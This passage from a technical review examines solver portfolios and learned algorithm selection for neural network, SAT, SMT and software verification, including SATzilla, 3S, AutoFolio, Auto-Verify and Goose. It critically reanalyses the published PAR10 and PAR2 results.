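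König measured CPU time to account for extra cores, which cloud providers charge for. The portfolio and the baseline in each comparison had the same budget per query, which was 38,400 CPU seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus. For MIPVerify, a portfolio of four therefore had 9,600 seconds of wall-clock time. The PAR10 scores cover only "solvable" queries, which the portfolio or at least one baseline solved in time.

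| Verifier and queries | Baseline | Timeouts, baseline | Timeouts, portfolio | PAR10, baseline (CPU s) | PAR10, portfolio (CPU s) | Ratio | Ratio with timeouts counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robust network | 32 cores | 21.29% | 14.96% | 39,772 | 8,478 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| MIPVerify, robust network | 4 cores | 17.74% | 14.96% | 22,065 | 8,478 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| MIPVerify, robust network | 1 core | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 | 8,478 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
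| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1 core | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 | 1,844 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Venus, robust network | 1 core | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 | 636 | 10.3 | 3 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 2 cores | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 | 272 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 2 cores | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 | 443 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The last column, which is not in the thesis, is calculated from the published scores and timeout counts by counting each unfinished run at its actual time budget instead of ten times that budget.

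### What the factors measure

The 4.7-fold saving for MIPVerify comes from comparing four cores with 32. Gurobi splits a single query poorly across many cores, so with the same CPU budget its default configuration solved fewer queries on 32 cores than on one. Compared with running one query per core, which makes better use of CPU time, the saving is 2.4-fold.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the penalty for timeouts. PAR10 counts each one as 384,000 CPU seconds. König and colleagues reported 8,646 solvable queries for this network in their 2021 paper, of which the portfolio timed out on 142 and the single-core default on 412. The penalties account for about 6,300 of the portfolio's average of 8,478 seconds and 18,300 of the default's 20,117. On the queries that each solved, the portfolio used about 2,200 CPU seconds on average and the default 1,900, though the portfolio's average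 includes some harder queries. If each timeout is counted as 38,400 seconds instead, the portfolio's advantage falls to a factor of 1.3.

Counting only solvable images further overstates the portfolio's advantage, because it leaves out the 1,354 images on which every setup used its whole budget without success. With them included, the portfolio uses about 7,600 CPU seconds per image on average, 9% less than the 8,350 used by the single-core default. At that rate, the portfolio makes up for the 192 hours of search after about 950 queries, if each search used one core.

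The portfolio did settle more queries, however, on the same budget. It solved 378 queries on which the single-core default timed out, and timed out on 108 that the default solved. Nearly all the progress was in proofs, according to the published bounds on the share of images with a violation. The verifier proved robustness for 76.1% of images instead of 72.4%, while the share with a known violation barely moved, from 14.36% to 14.43%. By this measure, the portfolio reduced the undecided queries from 13.2% to 9.4%, a larger drop than the timeouts suggest. MIPVerify searches for the closest violation, so some of its timeouts are probably runs that had found a violation but had not yet ruled out a closer one.

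Switching to another verifier would have helped about as much as the configuration search. Venus with its default settings, on one core and with less than half the CPU budget, left 9.8% of queries on the same network undecided, compared with 6.1% for the configured Venus portfolio.

The gains for Venus are larger, but their baselines differ. The factor of 10.3 is relative to Venus's default settings, because its developers had not published recommended ones for that network. On mnistnet and ACAS Xu, the baseline used the developers' recommended settings, which makes the factor of 7.3 more convincing. Venus normally adds its own cuts, extra constraints that shrink the search space, and switches off some of Gurobi's parameters for cuts. In the portfolio, König turned Venus's cuts off so that SMAC could configure Gurobi's. None of the published comparisons isolates the effect of this change,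 so part of the gain may come from it rather than from SMAC's search.

Nearly all of the factor of 3.0 on ACAS Xu comes from one query, which the portfolio solved but the baseline timed out on. That timeout adds about 850 seconds to the baseline's average and so accounts for most of the 871-second difference between the averages. The figures also include the 20 queries on which König built the portfolio.

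König acknowledges that configuration cannot make a verifier handle a network that is far too large for it. The study also did not configure the verifiers' own parameters. A selector that always ran only the right configuration from a portfolio of four would use a quarter of the portfolio's CPU time, but it would have to identify that configuration in advance.

### Portfolios across verifiers

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) extended the approach from configurations of one verifier to several verifiers. It presents a Python package that installs and runs α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and the GPU-based branch-and-bound tool OVAL-BaB through one interface. The package can tune the verifiers' parameters, build portfolios with Hydra and run them in parallel. It uses a newer version of SMAC, described in *SMAC3*, which can handle parameters that matter only when another parameter has a certain value.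 For example, the setting that controls how α,β-CROWN attacks a network has no effect if the user skips the attack.

In Auto-Verify, each round of Hydra chooses a verifier by the performance of its default configuration, then tunes that verifier. This keeps the search manageable, since the four tools have between 14 and 40 tunable parameters each. However, this approach can miss a verifier that performs poorly by default but would be excellent after tuning.

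Spek built two portfolios for each set of queries. One used only default configurations. For the other, Hydra spent 90% of its time on tuning. Each search had 24 hours. The tests ran on a machine with 32 cores and two GPUs. A single verifier could use all of it, while the members of a portfolio shared the cores equally and each GPU tool had one GPU. Wall-clock time is therefore a fair measure here, because every run occupied the same hardware. The cutoff was five minutes for the MNIST and CIFAR queries and ten for the 32 TLL queries, whose networks have a special structure that makes them easier to verify. Errors count as unsolved:

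| | MNIST, unsolved of 2,500 | MNIST, hours | CIFAR, unsolved of 3,300 | CIFAR, hours | TLL, unsolved of 32 | TLL, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 141 | 16.6 | 2,701 | 226.4 | 11 | 1.90 |
| α,β-CROWN | 99 | 15.3 | 482 | 46.7 | 10 | 1.73 |
| OVAL-BaB | 1,199 | 102.6 | 2,072 | 175.4 | 11 | 1.91 |
| VeriNet | 370 | 40.6 | 1,237 | 109.7 | 15 | 3.53 |
| Default portfolio | 92 | 10.3 | 430 | 42.5 | 10 | 1.72 |
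| Tuned portfolio | 104 | 11.1 | 808 | 73.9 | 10 | 1.71 |

All three default portfolios consisted of nnenum, α,β-CROWN and OVAL-BaB. On MNIST, the portfolio was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, the best single tool, but solved only seven more queries. It saved about seven seconds per query, which is roughly the difference between the median times of nnenum (2.6 seconds) and α,β-CROWN (9.4 seconds), so most of the benefit came from solving easy queries faster. On CIFAR, the portfolio was 1.1 times as fast and solved 52 (1.8%) more queries.

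Tuning did not help. The tuned portfolio was 8% slower than the default one on MNIST and 74% slower on CIFAR, where it also left nearly twice as many queries unsolved. On TLL it was 0.3% faster, which means little with 32 queries. The CIFAR portfolio contained two configurations of α,β-CROWN and one of nnenum, which crashed on 82% of the CIFAR queries when it ran alone. It left out OVAL-BaB, the only tool that never crashed on those queries.

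Spek gives three reasons for the difficulty: long running times, queries too varied for a small sample to represent, and crashes. When Spek ran random configurations of α,β-CROWN on MNIST queries, 30% of the runs ended in an error. Verifiers rarely document which combinations of settings are valid, so the search wastes time on invalid ones. Gurobi is a mature commercial product with well-documented parameters, which may be one reason König's search succeeded. König also gave the search eight times as much time. Developers avoid the problem by tuning by hand, and three of the four tools entered VNN-COMP with a different configuration for each benchmark.

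A software fault casts some doubt on Spek's tuned results. Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, found that Auto-Verify did not pass the tuned settings to the verifiers when it ran a portfolio, so they all used their default configurations. If Spek's version had this fault, the tuned portfolios were only different selections of untuned verifiers. The CIFAR result suggests that Spek's version did not have the fault, because two default copies of α,β-CROWN should not fail on far more queries than one, but this is not conclusive.

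Cotino corrected the fault and tuned portfolios of one, two or three nnenum configurations on between 8 and 512 MNIST queries, allowing 24 hours for each search. None of them beat nnenum's default configuration, which had a PAR10 of 339 seconds and 143 timeouts. The best tuned portfolio, with two configurations and 256 training queries, had a similar PAR10 of 346 seconds but 276 timeouts. Most of the others had a PAR10 of around 500 seconds. The published table gives identical results for one and two configurations at three training set sizes, which looks like a copying error.

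The tuned configurations were slower than the default even on the queries used to tune them. A working search should at least match the default on those queries, because the default is one of the configurations it can return. Cotino therefore suspects that the tuning code has another fault and recommends checking Auto-Verify's implementation of Hydra first. Until someone does, these experiments cannot show whether different configurations of nnenum complement each other.

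## Predicting the best solver for each instance

A parallel portfolio uses computing time on all its solvers, whereas a selector runs only the one it predicts will do best. Most methods for making this prediction come from SAT solving.

### Rice's formulation

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1976, described the task in a form that researchers still use. It has four parts:

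- the problem space P, which contains all the queries that may come up
- the feature space F, with a function f that gives each query x its features f(x)
- the algorithm space A, which contains the available algorithms
- the performance p(a, x) of algorithm a on query x, such as its running time

The task is to find a mapping S from features to algorithms so that the chosen algorithm, S(f(x)), performs as well as possible on the queries in P. S depends only on the features, so it assigns the same algorithm to any two queries with identical features.

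Suppose the five queries in the example with solvers A, B and C have sizes 3, 5, 20, 4 and 40, and that size is their only feature. The mapping "run A if the size is below 10, otherwise run B" picks the fastest solver for every query that can be solved. If measuring the size takes no time, the mapping's PAR10 score is 213, the same as the virtual best solver's. In practice nobody knows the right mapping, so one runs every algorithm on training queries and fits a mapping to the results. Practical methods for this appeared only around 2000.

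### How SATzilla chooses a solver

SATzilla, a selector for SAT, first competed in 2003. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes the much improved version that entered the 2007 SAT competition. Xu and colleagues ran seven solvers on 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, with a cutoff of 1,200 CPU seconds. The published average times imply that this took roughly 290 CPU days. About half of that time went on the 32% of formulas that no solver finished, which they then discarded.

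For a new formula, SATzilla goes through these steps:

1. It runs one or two presolvers for a few seconds without looking at the formula. On random and handcrafted formulas, these are March_dl04 for five seconds and SAPS, a local search solver, for two.
2. If neither finds an answer, it calculates 48 features. They include the number of variables and clauses, statistics on which variables occur together, and measurements from one-second trial runs of simple solvers.
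3. One model per solver predicts how long that solver would take.
4. SATzilla runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If it crashes, SATzilla runs the next best.
5. If the features take more than 60 seconds, SATzilla skips the prediction and runs a backup solver, the one that did best on earlier formulas with the same problem.

March_dl04 solved 47.8% of the random formulas in its five seconds, and SAPS solved 28.8% of the rest. Presolving also removes easy formulas from the training data, so the models are trained on harder ones. But it takes up to seven seconds on every formula that the presolvers do not solve.

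#### The running-time models

Each model predicts the logarithm of the running time as a weighted sum of selected features and products of two features. Ridge regression finds the weights w that give the smallest squared error, with a small penalty on large weights:

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ y

Each row of the matrix Φ holds the features and products for one training formula, y holds the logarithms of the measured times, I is the identity matrix, and δ is 0.001. Without the logarithm, a few very long runs would dominate the fit.

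Timeouts are hard to model because their true running times are unknown. Xu and colleagues first treat each one as a run of 1,200 seconds and fit the model. They then replace each timeout with the model's predicted time, given that the run takes more than 1,200 seconds, and refit, repeating until the values settle. For example, if the model predicts 1,000 seconds for a run that timed out, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the run counts as about 2,800 seconds in the next fit. Xu and colleagues had found earlier that leaving timeouts out, or always counting them as the cutoff, gave significantly worse models.

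Models trained only on satisfiable formulas, or only on unsatisfiable ones, predict better than models trained on both, but whether a new formula is satisfiable is unknown until it is solved. SATzilla therefore uses a classifier on the formula's features to estimate the probability that it is satisfiable, and combines the two models' predictions using this probability. The classifier was right for 94% of random formulas, 92% of industrial ones and 70% of handcrafted ones.

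Xu and colleagues also left out some solvers. A solver that is occasionally the best can still make a selector worse if the selector often picks it by mistake. The version for random formulas used only three of the seven solvers.

#### Competition results

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 competition, which had more than 30 entrants per category. Xu and colleagues also compared it with the best of its component solvers, counting presolving and feature computation in its running time. On average, SATzilla was more than three times as fast on random formulas and took about 45% less time on handcrafted ones, but it was only 23% faster on industrial formulas. Computing features for the industrial formulas took 14 seconds on average, and on 15.5% of those in the test set SATzilla reached the 60-second limit and had to use the backup solver.

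In 2009 it again won three gold and two other medals. In 2011 its developers stayed out of the main contest to avoid discouraging work on new solvers, but two other portfolio systems, 3S and ppfolio, won seven gold and 16 other medals. Lindauer and colleagues report that the organisers then barred portfolios and selectors for several years to direct attention back to individual solvers, and later admitted them to a special track.

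### Weighting mistakes by their cost

A selector does not need to know how long each solver will take, only which one will be fastest. One can therefore train it to classify formulas by their best solver, but ordinary classification treats all mistakes alike. Xu, Hutter and colleagues introduced a different kind of classification in *Hydra-MIP*, and SATzilla adopted it in 2011. For every pair of solvers i and j, it trains a random forest of 99 decision trees to predict which of the two performs better. Each training query q counts with the weight

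weight(q) = |P(q, i) − P(q, j)|

where P(q, i) is the performance of solver i on q. Under PAR10, solvers A and B in the example differ by 30 seconds on query 1, 980 on query 2, 970 on query 3 and 5 on query 4. They both time out on query 5, which has weight zero. A tree that misjudges queries 1 and 4 therefore loses 35 seconds in total, while one that misjudges only query 2 loses 980. Ordinary classification would prefer the second tree because it makes fewer mistakes.

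SATzilla uses one forest for each pair of solvers, so m solvers need m(m − 1)/2 forests, or 153 for the 18 solvers in the 2011 industrial category. Each forest votes for one solver in its pair, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on the 2011 competition data, with a cutoff of 5,000 seconds. The last two rows before the feature times show what a perfect choice among the same solvers would achieve and how much of that improvement SATzilla 2011 recovered, calculated from the solved percentages:

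| | Industrial | Handcrafted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component, formulas solved | 71.7% | 49.7% | 60.3% |
| SATzilla 2009 (running-time models) | 70.3% | 63.0% | 80.3% |
| SATzilla 2011 (weighted pairs) | 75.3% | 66.0% | 80.8% |
| Perfect choice for each formula | 84.3% | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 29% | 68% | 94% |
| Mean time for features (CPU seconds) | 158.5 | 51.8 | 31.4 |

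The new method mattered most on industrial formulas, where the old one did worse than running Glucose2, the best single solver. Most industrial solvers derive from MiniSAT, and their running times are closely correlated, which limits the gain from choosing among them. Even so, always choosing the best solver would have solved 12.6 percentage points more formulas than Glucose2, so the gain was also small because predictions were poorer and features took longer to compute.

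### Neighbours, clusters and schedules

The selector 3S, which Kadioglu and colleagues introduced in 2011, chooses a solver without a model of running times. According to *Parallel SAT Solver Selection and Scheduling* (Malitsky, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2012), it calculates the same 48 features as SATzilla and finds the k training formulas whose features are closest to those of the new formula. It then picks the solver that solved the most of these neighbours within the time limit, breaking ties in favour of the faster one.

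This choice gets only 90% of the available time. In the first 10%, 3S runs a schedule of solvers that is the same for every formula. An integer program finds this schedule during training:

minimise (C + 1) · Σ_i y_i + Σ_{s,t} t · x_{s,t}

subject to y_i + Σ_{(s,t) solves i} x_{s,t} ≥ 1 for every training formula i, and Σ_{s,t} t · x_{s,t} ≤ C

Here C is the time available for the schedule. The variable x_{s,t} is 1 if the schedule runs solver s for t seconds, and y_i is 1 if the schedule leaves formula i unsolved. The first constraint requires every formula to be solved by a scheduled run or counted as unsolved. The factor C + 1 ensures that solving one more formula outweighs any saving in time.

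With solvers A, B and C and 50 seconds, the best schedule is A for 20 seconds and then B for 30. It leaves only query 5 unsolved and scores 51 + 50 = 101. Running only A for 20 seconds leaves two queries unsolved and scores 2 · 51 + 20 = 122. The chosen schedule has a PAR10 of 217 under the original cutoff of 100 seconds, almost as good as the virtual best solver, without using any features. However, its time limits fit these five queries exactly, so A would miss a similar query that takes it 21 seconds. If the best schedule does not fill its share of the time, 3S lengthens every run in proportion, which gives some protection.

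3S won gold medals for random and handcrafted formulas in 2011. Its nearest-neighbour part can work without the rest of 3S. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) used it to build a selector that was much simpler than SATzilla and, according to Nikolić, more efficient.

Another approach, ISAC, divides the training queries into clusters with similar features and records the best solver for each cluster. It assigns each new query the solver of the nearest cluster. However, queries with similar features can have different fastest solvers, even within one cluster. The later CSHC avoids this by splitting the training queries one feature at a time, each time choosing the split that most improves performance when each side uses its best solver.

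### AutoFolio and ASlib

Selectors have their own settings, such as the learning method, the number of neighbours, the presolving schedule and the treatment of missing features. *AutoFolio* (Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues, 2015) uses the configurator SMAC to choose these settings for claspfolio 2, a program that can imitate SATzilla, 3S, ISAC and several other selectors.

They tested it on 13 data sets from the Algorithm Selection Library (ASlib), which stores them in a common format. Each data set contains every solver's performance on every query, together with the queries' features, so researchers can compare selectors without running any solvers. The numbers below show by what factor each method improved on the PAR10 of the single best solver, leaving out queries that no solver solved. A number below 1 means the method was worse.

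| Data set | Fixed schedule | Like 3S | Like ISAC | Like SATzilla 2011 | AutoFolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 2011, handcrafted | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| SAT 2011, industrial | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| SAT 2011, random | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 15.4 |
| SAT 2012, random | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Constraint problems, 2014 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Geometric mean of all 13 sets | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

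AutoFolio significantly improved on claspfolio 2's default settings for 8 of the 13 data sets. However, a fixed schedule that ignores features beat AutoFolio on the handcrafted formulas of 2011, and the imitation of 3S beat it on the constraint problems.

Small design decisions can determine whether selection helps. On the random formulas of 2012, every method except AutoFolio did worse than the single best solver, but filling in missing features with their average raised the SATzilla-like method from a factor of 0.9 to 1.2. A negative result with one selector on one set of queries is therefore weak evidence against selection in general.

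### Learning without a training phase

All these selectors need measured running times for every solver before they can choose one. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber note in *Algorithm Selection as a Bandit Problem with Unbounded Losses* (2008) that collecting these measurements can take a prohibitive amount of computing time. They instead let the selector learn as it works through a sequence of queries. This makes selection a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far.

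*MedleySolver* (Pimpalkhare, Mora and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to SMT solvers. For each query, it ranks all the solvers and runs them in that order, each with its own time limit, until one finds an answer. A poor first choice then wastes only part of the time, and MedleySolver may learn about several solvers from a single query.

One version of MedleySolver keeps a probability distribution for each solver's chance of success and updates it after every run. At the start, all values are equally likely. The mean is 9/11, or 0.82, after eight successes and one failure, and 9/39, or 0.23, after eight successes and 29 failures. MedleySolver draws a random number from each distribution and ranks the solvers by these numbers, so a solver with few runs can still go first. Another version ranks solvers by their results on the most similar earlier queries, using 24 features that are quick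 to calculate. A second model estimates how long it is worth running each solver before moving on.

MedleySolver solved 1,813 of 2,000 queries, 128 more than the best single solver. This was 93.9% of the virtual best solver's total, compared with 87.3% for the best single solver, so MedleySolver gained about half of what a perfect selector could have. Its PAR2 score was 59.8% of the best single solver's. The strongest competing method, which trains in advance, took longer to train than MedleySolver took to process all 2,000 queries. Learning while solving suits people with many similar queries to solve in a row, such as someone checking one neural network on thousands of images.

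### When selection fails

Selection can help only if the solvers complement each other. In Amadini and colleagues' travelling salesman collection, one solver could solve almost every instance, so the selector RF had little to gain, and it did much worse than that solver. A selector would also have had little to gain from the GPU verifiers in VNN-COMP 2022, because β-CROWN dominated the others.

The features also have to distinguish instances that need different solvers. *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (Leeson and Dwyer, 2022) gives an example of two short programs that start with x = 0 and y = 1 and loop while x is zero. In the first program, the loop adds 2 to x and stops after one pass. The program then adds 1 to y, which makes x and y equal, as the property requires. The second program swaps the two additions, so its loop increases y forever.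 The property still holds because the program never reaches the check. A verifier that follows loops for a fixed number of steps can prove the first program correct but not the second. A selector that only counts loops, variables and statements has to choose the same verifier for both.

Informative features are of little use if computing them takes too long. For some industrial SAT formulas, computing SATzilla's features took 1,200 seconds, as long as the cutoff for solving them. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) therefore describes a version that first predicts, from the number of variables and clauses, whether computing the features will take more than 90 seconds. If so, it skips them and runs the backup solver.

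Finally, future queries have to resemble the training queries. 3S learned only from formulas that predated the 2011 SAT competition, and it solved 54.3% of the competition's handcrafted formulas. SATzilla 2011, trained and tested on different parts of the competition's formulas, solved 66.0%. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because SATzilla also had newer solvers, and they expect that 3S would have done better with the same data. The usual test of a selector splits one collection at random into training and test queries, which hides this problem because both parts have the same origin.

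According to *MFH* (Su, Deng and colleagues, 2025), most earlier selectors for software verification become much less accurate after minor changes to a program or when new verifiers become available.

### Selectors for SMT and software verification

MachSMT applies SATzilla's ideas to SMT, whose formulas can involve numbers, arrays, text and other data types. It calculates up to 196 features, such as how often each operator occurs and how deeply quantifiers are nested. In *Algorithm Selection for SMT*, Scott, Niemetz and colleagues (2023) chose only features that can be read off the formula's text, without the trial runs that SATzilla uses. If a feature is not ready within ten seconds, MachSMT records −1 and continues. It then combines the features into a smaller set of numbers to make learning easier. To rank the solvers, it uses either one model per solver that predicts running time or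 one model per pair of solvers that compares them.

Scott, Niemetz and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of MachSMT on the 2019 SMT competition, where it improved on the winner in 49 of 102 logics and tracks. In the 2023 study, MachSMT beat the best solver in 57 divisions of the 2019 and 2020 competitions, with up to 99.4% lower PAR2 scores. When it selected among 23 configurations of a single solver, cvc5, it solved 898 more queries than the version of cvc5 that had entered the competition.

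Per-instance selection has even more potential in software verification. Leeson and Dwyer report that nearly 10% of the 15,000 problems in one edition of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, could be solved by only one verifier. Of the 20 verifiers for C programs, 19 solved at least four problems that no other tool could, and some solved hundreds of such problems.

Leeson and Dwyer's selector, Graves, replaces counted features with a graph of the program. The nodes come from the program's syntax tree, and extra edges show which statement can run after which, where values flow, and which function calls which. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node with information from its neighbours and learns which nodes matter most. It then compresses the graph into a list of numbers, which a second network uses to score each verifier. The two programs with the swapped additions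 have different graphs, so Graves can choose a different verifier for each.

On a test set drawn from more than 8,000 problems, Graves chose among ten verifiers and verified 9% more problems than the best single one. It also improved on earlier selectors by 12%, or eight percentage points. In König and colleagues' comparison of neural network verifiers, perfect selection would have gained between 1.4% and 9.6%, so Graves's gain was about as large as the maximum possible there.

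MFH, the 2025 selector by Su and colleagues, first predicts which verification techniques suit a program and then looks for a verifier that uses them. In one of their examples, a loop adds 2 to a number about 134 million times. Verifiers that work through the loop step by step run out of time or memory, while AISE, which summarises what the loop does, finishes in 0.16 seconds. When a new verifier appears, MFH only has to retrain the part that matches techniques to verifiers. It standardises all variable and function names before building its graph, so renaming them does not affect the choice. If the chosen verifier fails, MFH reduces the weight of that verifier's techniques and chooses again.

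Su and colleagues tested MFH with 20 verifiers on over 15,000 tasks and measured an accuracy of 91.47%, which fell by only 0.84% when they added ten new verifiers. This is good evidence that MFH still works well when the set of verifiers changes, but accuracy alone does not show how much it improves on the best single verifier, which may already solve most of the tasks.

*A Portfolio-Based Solver for Constrained Horn Clauses* (Dobos-Kovács, Bajczi and Vörös, 2025) reports that about a third of the entries in SV-COMP 2025 used algorithm selection or a portfolio. CPAchecker and Theta, for example, choose among their own algorithms depending on the program, while CPV runs a portfolio of other tools.

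## Learned selection for neural network queries

Researchers have rarely applied selectors like SATzilla to neural network verification, and the two main attempts had opposite results. Goose, a tool from the universities of Waterloo and Toronto, almost halved the PAR2 score of α,β-CROWN on the queries of VNN-COMP 2021. A selector that chose among four configurations of Gurobi did slightly worse than the best single configuration.

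### Features of a query and what they cost

The features that take the least computation come from reading the network and property files. *Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning* (Scott, 2024) lists the ones that a later version of Goose uses. The first 157 describe the network: its file size, its input and output shapes, the number of layers of each type, and statistics on its parameters, such as the mean and percentiles. Seven more describe the property, for example by counting its inequalities and its uses of "and", "or" and "not".

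These features take almost no computation, but they hardly help someone who checks one network on thousands of images. The network is the same every time and the properties all have the same form, so a selector that used only these features would pick the same verifier for practically every image. The list also leaves out the radius, which can determine whether a proof takes seconds or hours.

To tell such queries apart, a selector has to compute something about the query itself:

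| Feature | What has to run first | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two highest scores on the original image | The network, once | How close the image is to a change of label |
| Number of undecided ReLUs | One pass of cheap bounds | The maximum depth of the branch-and-bound tree |
| Lower bound on the margin | An incomplete verifier | How much the bound must improve for a proof |
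| Smallest margin after an attack | An adversarial attack | How close the attack came to a violation |
| Size of the MIP encoding, before and after simplification | Bounds for each ReLU, then the solver's presolving step | How many either/or choices remain |
| Statistics on the linear relaxation and the first search node | The start of a MIP solver's run | How quickly the solver's bounds improve |
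| Number of branches, tree depth and current bounds | The verifier itself, for some seconds | Progress so far |

Branch-and-bound verifiers run an attack and compute quick bounds before they start splitting, so the features in the first four rows take almost no extra computation. König uses all four. The undecided ReLUs and the bounds also depend on the radius.

The MIP features take more computation to extract. Kareem used two solvers, CPLEX and SCIP, which produced 121 and 1,966 features per query. After Kareem removed duplicate and constant features, 81 and 363 remained for one digit classifier. Gurobi then solved each query from the beginning, so simplifying the problem and solving its first node during feature extraction did not shorten the later run.

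### How Goose chooses solvers

*Goose* (Scott, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that answers a query by calling up to 14 other solvers in turn. Six are complete: nnenum, the Reluplex algorithm in Marabou, and four that translate the network for the MIP solvers Gurobi and SCIP or the SMT solvers cvc5 and z3. Four give Gurobi or SCIP a translation with looser bounds, which is faster but incomplete. The remaining four only look for violations, two by projected gradient descent and two by trying random inputs.

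For each query, Goose goes through these steps:

1. It splits the query into subproblems. Each one limits every input and output to a range and adds linear conditions on the outputs that must all hold at once. For example, a query that asks whether a collision-avoidance network can ever give either of two forbidden advisories becomes two subproblems.
2. It computes about 500 features for each subproblem. Some of them merely encode which solver the prediction is for.
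3. A neural network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons predicts how long that solver will take on the subproblem and how likely the answer is to be sat or unsat. Unlike SATzilla, Goose needs only one such model for all solvers, and its training data need not contain a run of every solver on every query.
4. Goose averages the predicted chance of sat over all solvers and starts with the subproblem most likely to be sat.
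5. It divides the time for this subproblem among the solvers and runs them one after another, starting with the one that has the shortest predicted time.
6. If any subproblem remains open after all of them have had their turn, Goose begins another round with a longer time limit.

Sorting the subproblems can save time only on sat queries, where one violation is enough to answer the query. On an unsat query, Goose has to solve every subproblem regardless of order.

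#### Dividing the time

Goose divides the time with the softmin function, which gives solver s the share

share(s) = exp(−x_s) / Σ_i exp(−x_i)

where x_s is the predicted score of solver s. Scott and colleagues trained the model on the logarithm of the PAR2 score. If this is the natural logarithm, exp(−x_s) is one divided by the predicted time, so each solver's share is inversely proportional to its predicted time.

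Suppose Goose predicts 2, 10 and 40 seconds for three solvers and has 30 seconds for the round. The shares are proportional to 1/2, 1/10 and 1/40, so the solvers get 80%, 16% and 4% of the round, or 24, 4.8 and 1.2 seconds. The first solver can take up to twelve times as long as predicted and still finish. The other two also run in case the predictions are badly wrong, though neither would finish in this round if its own prediction were right. If softmin were applied to the times themselves instead of their logarithms, the first solver would get 99.97% of the round, almost the same as running it alone.

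According to Scott, the predicted scores are often far from the true ones, but the differences between the predictions are informative. This way of dividing the time depends only on those differences, because adding the same number to every prediction leaves the shares unchanged.

#### Why growing time limits cost little

Goose starts with a short time limit because solver running times tend to be either very short or very long. A failed round takes little time, and the next one has a longer limit.

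Suppose a single solver needs T seconds for a query, its limit doubles from one round to the next, and it starts from scratch each time. If it succeeds with limit L, it must have failed with L/2, so L is less than 2T. The earlier rounds lasted L/2 + L/4 + … seconds, which sums to less than L. All the rounds together, including the last one at its full length, therefore take less than 2L, and

total time < 2L < 4T

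If the last round ends as soon as the solver finds an answer, the total is below 3T. For example, a solver that needs 33 seconds and starts with a limit of 1 second fails six times, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 seconds. It then succeeds after another 33 seconds, for a total of 96 seconds, or 2.9 times as long as a single run without a limit.

Sharing the rounds among several solvers raises the bound on total time. A solver that needs T seconds and gets a constant share w of each round can finish only in a round of at least T/w seconds, so the bound becomes 4T/w. This is 5T for a solver with 80% of each round, but 25T for one with 16%. Growing limits therefore add little overhead only if the model gives a large share to a solver that can solve the query.

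A cutoff also makes the rounds more harmful. With a cutoff of 300 seconds and rounds of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, only 90 seconds remain for a fourth round, so a solver that needs between 120 and 300 seconds would settle the query on its own but not within the rounds.

In the later version that Scott describes, the model also uses failures as features. After a failed round, it predicts again with new information, for example that Marabou has already spent more than two seconds on the subproblem. Scott gives the case of a query that the model wrongly predicts to be sat. Goose first spends much of its time on projected gradient descent, which cannot prove the query unsat. Once this fails, the features change and a complete solver can receive most of the next round.

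### What Goose gained

Scott and colleagues tested Goose on more than 800 queries from VNN-COMP 2021 and compared it with 13 tools that had entered the competition. Goose's PAR2 scores summed to 42,917 seconds, 47.3% less than the 81,456 seconds of the winner, α,β-CROWN. VeriNet's scores summed to 96,584 seconds.

This result is more convincing because Goose was trained and tested on queries from different sources. Scott and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 random queries from a generator, with a limit of 30 seconds per solver, rather than on competition queries.

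The comparison is less useful for judging selection itself, because Goose could not choose α,β-CROWN. Goose might have won because it chose well or because its components were strong. Scott and colleagues did not report results for the individual components, a perfect choice among them, or a fixed schedule. A few seconds of projected gradient descent followed by Gurobi would have been an obvious schedule to try, since both did particularly well.

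Scott's thesis fills some of these gaps. It tests the later version, whose model has only 128 neurons per layer and about 200 features, with parts of it switched off. The scores are again sums of PAR2 in seconds, over nearly 900 queries from 2021 and more than 1,500 from 2022:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose, complete | 50,765 | 122,883 |
| Goose without sorting subproblems by chance of sat | 50,807 | 138,060 |
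| Goose with predicted times only | 67,260 | 147,065 |
| Goose with growing limits only | 109,041 | 176,079 |
| α,β-CROWN | 81,456 | 162,076 |
| Perfect choice among the competition tools | 52,044 | 69,764 |

The complete version improved on α,β-CROWN by 37.7% for 2021, less than the 47.3% reported in the earlier paper. For 2022, the text of the thesis gives an improvement of 25.6%, but the improvement calculated from the scores in its table is 24.2%.

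The version with growing limits but no predicted times did worse than α,β-CROWN in both years, by 34% and 9%, so Goose's components were not strong enough to win without the model. Adding the predicted times more than halved the score in 2021 and lowered it by 22% in 2022. This is the best evidence that a learned choice helps in neural network verification, but a good fixed schedule might have done as well. Scott does not explain how the version without predictions divided its time, and an equal division among 14 solvers would be a poor schedule.

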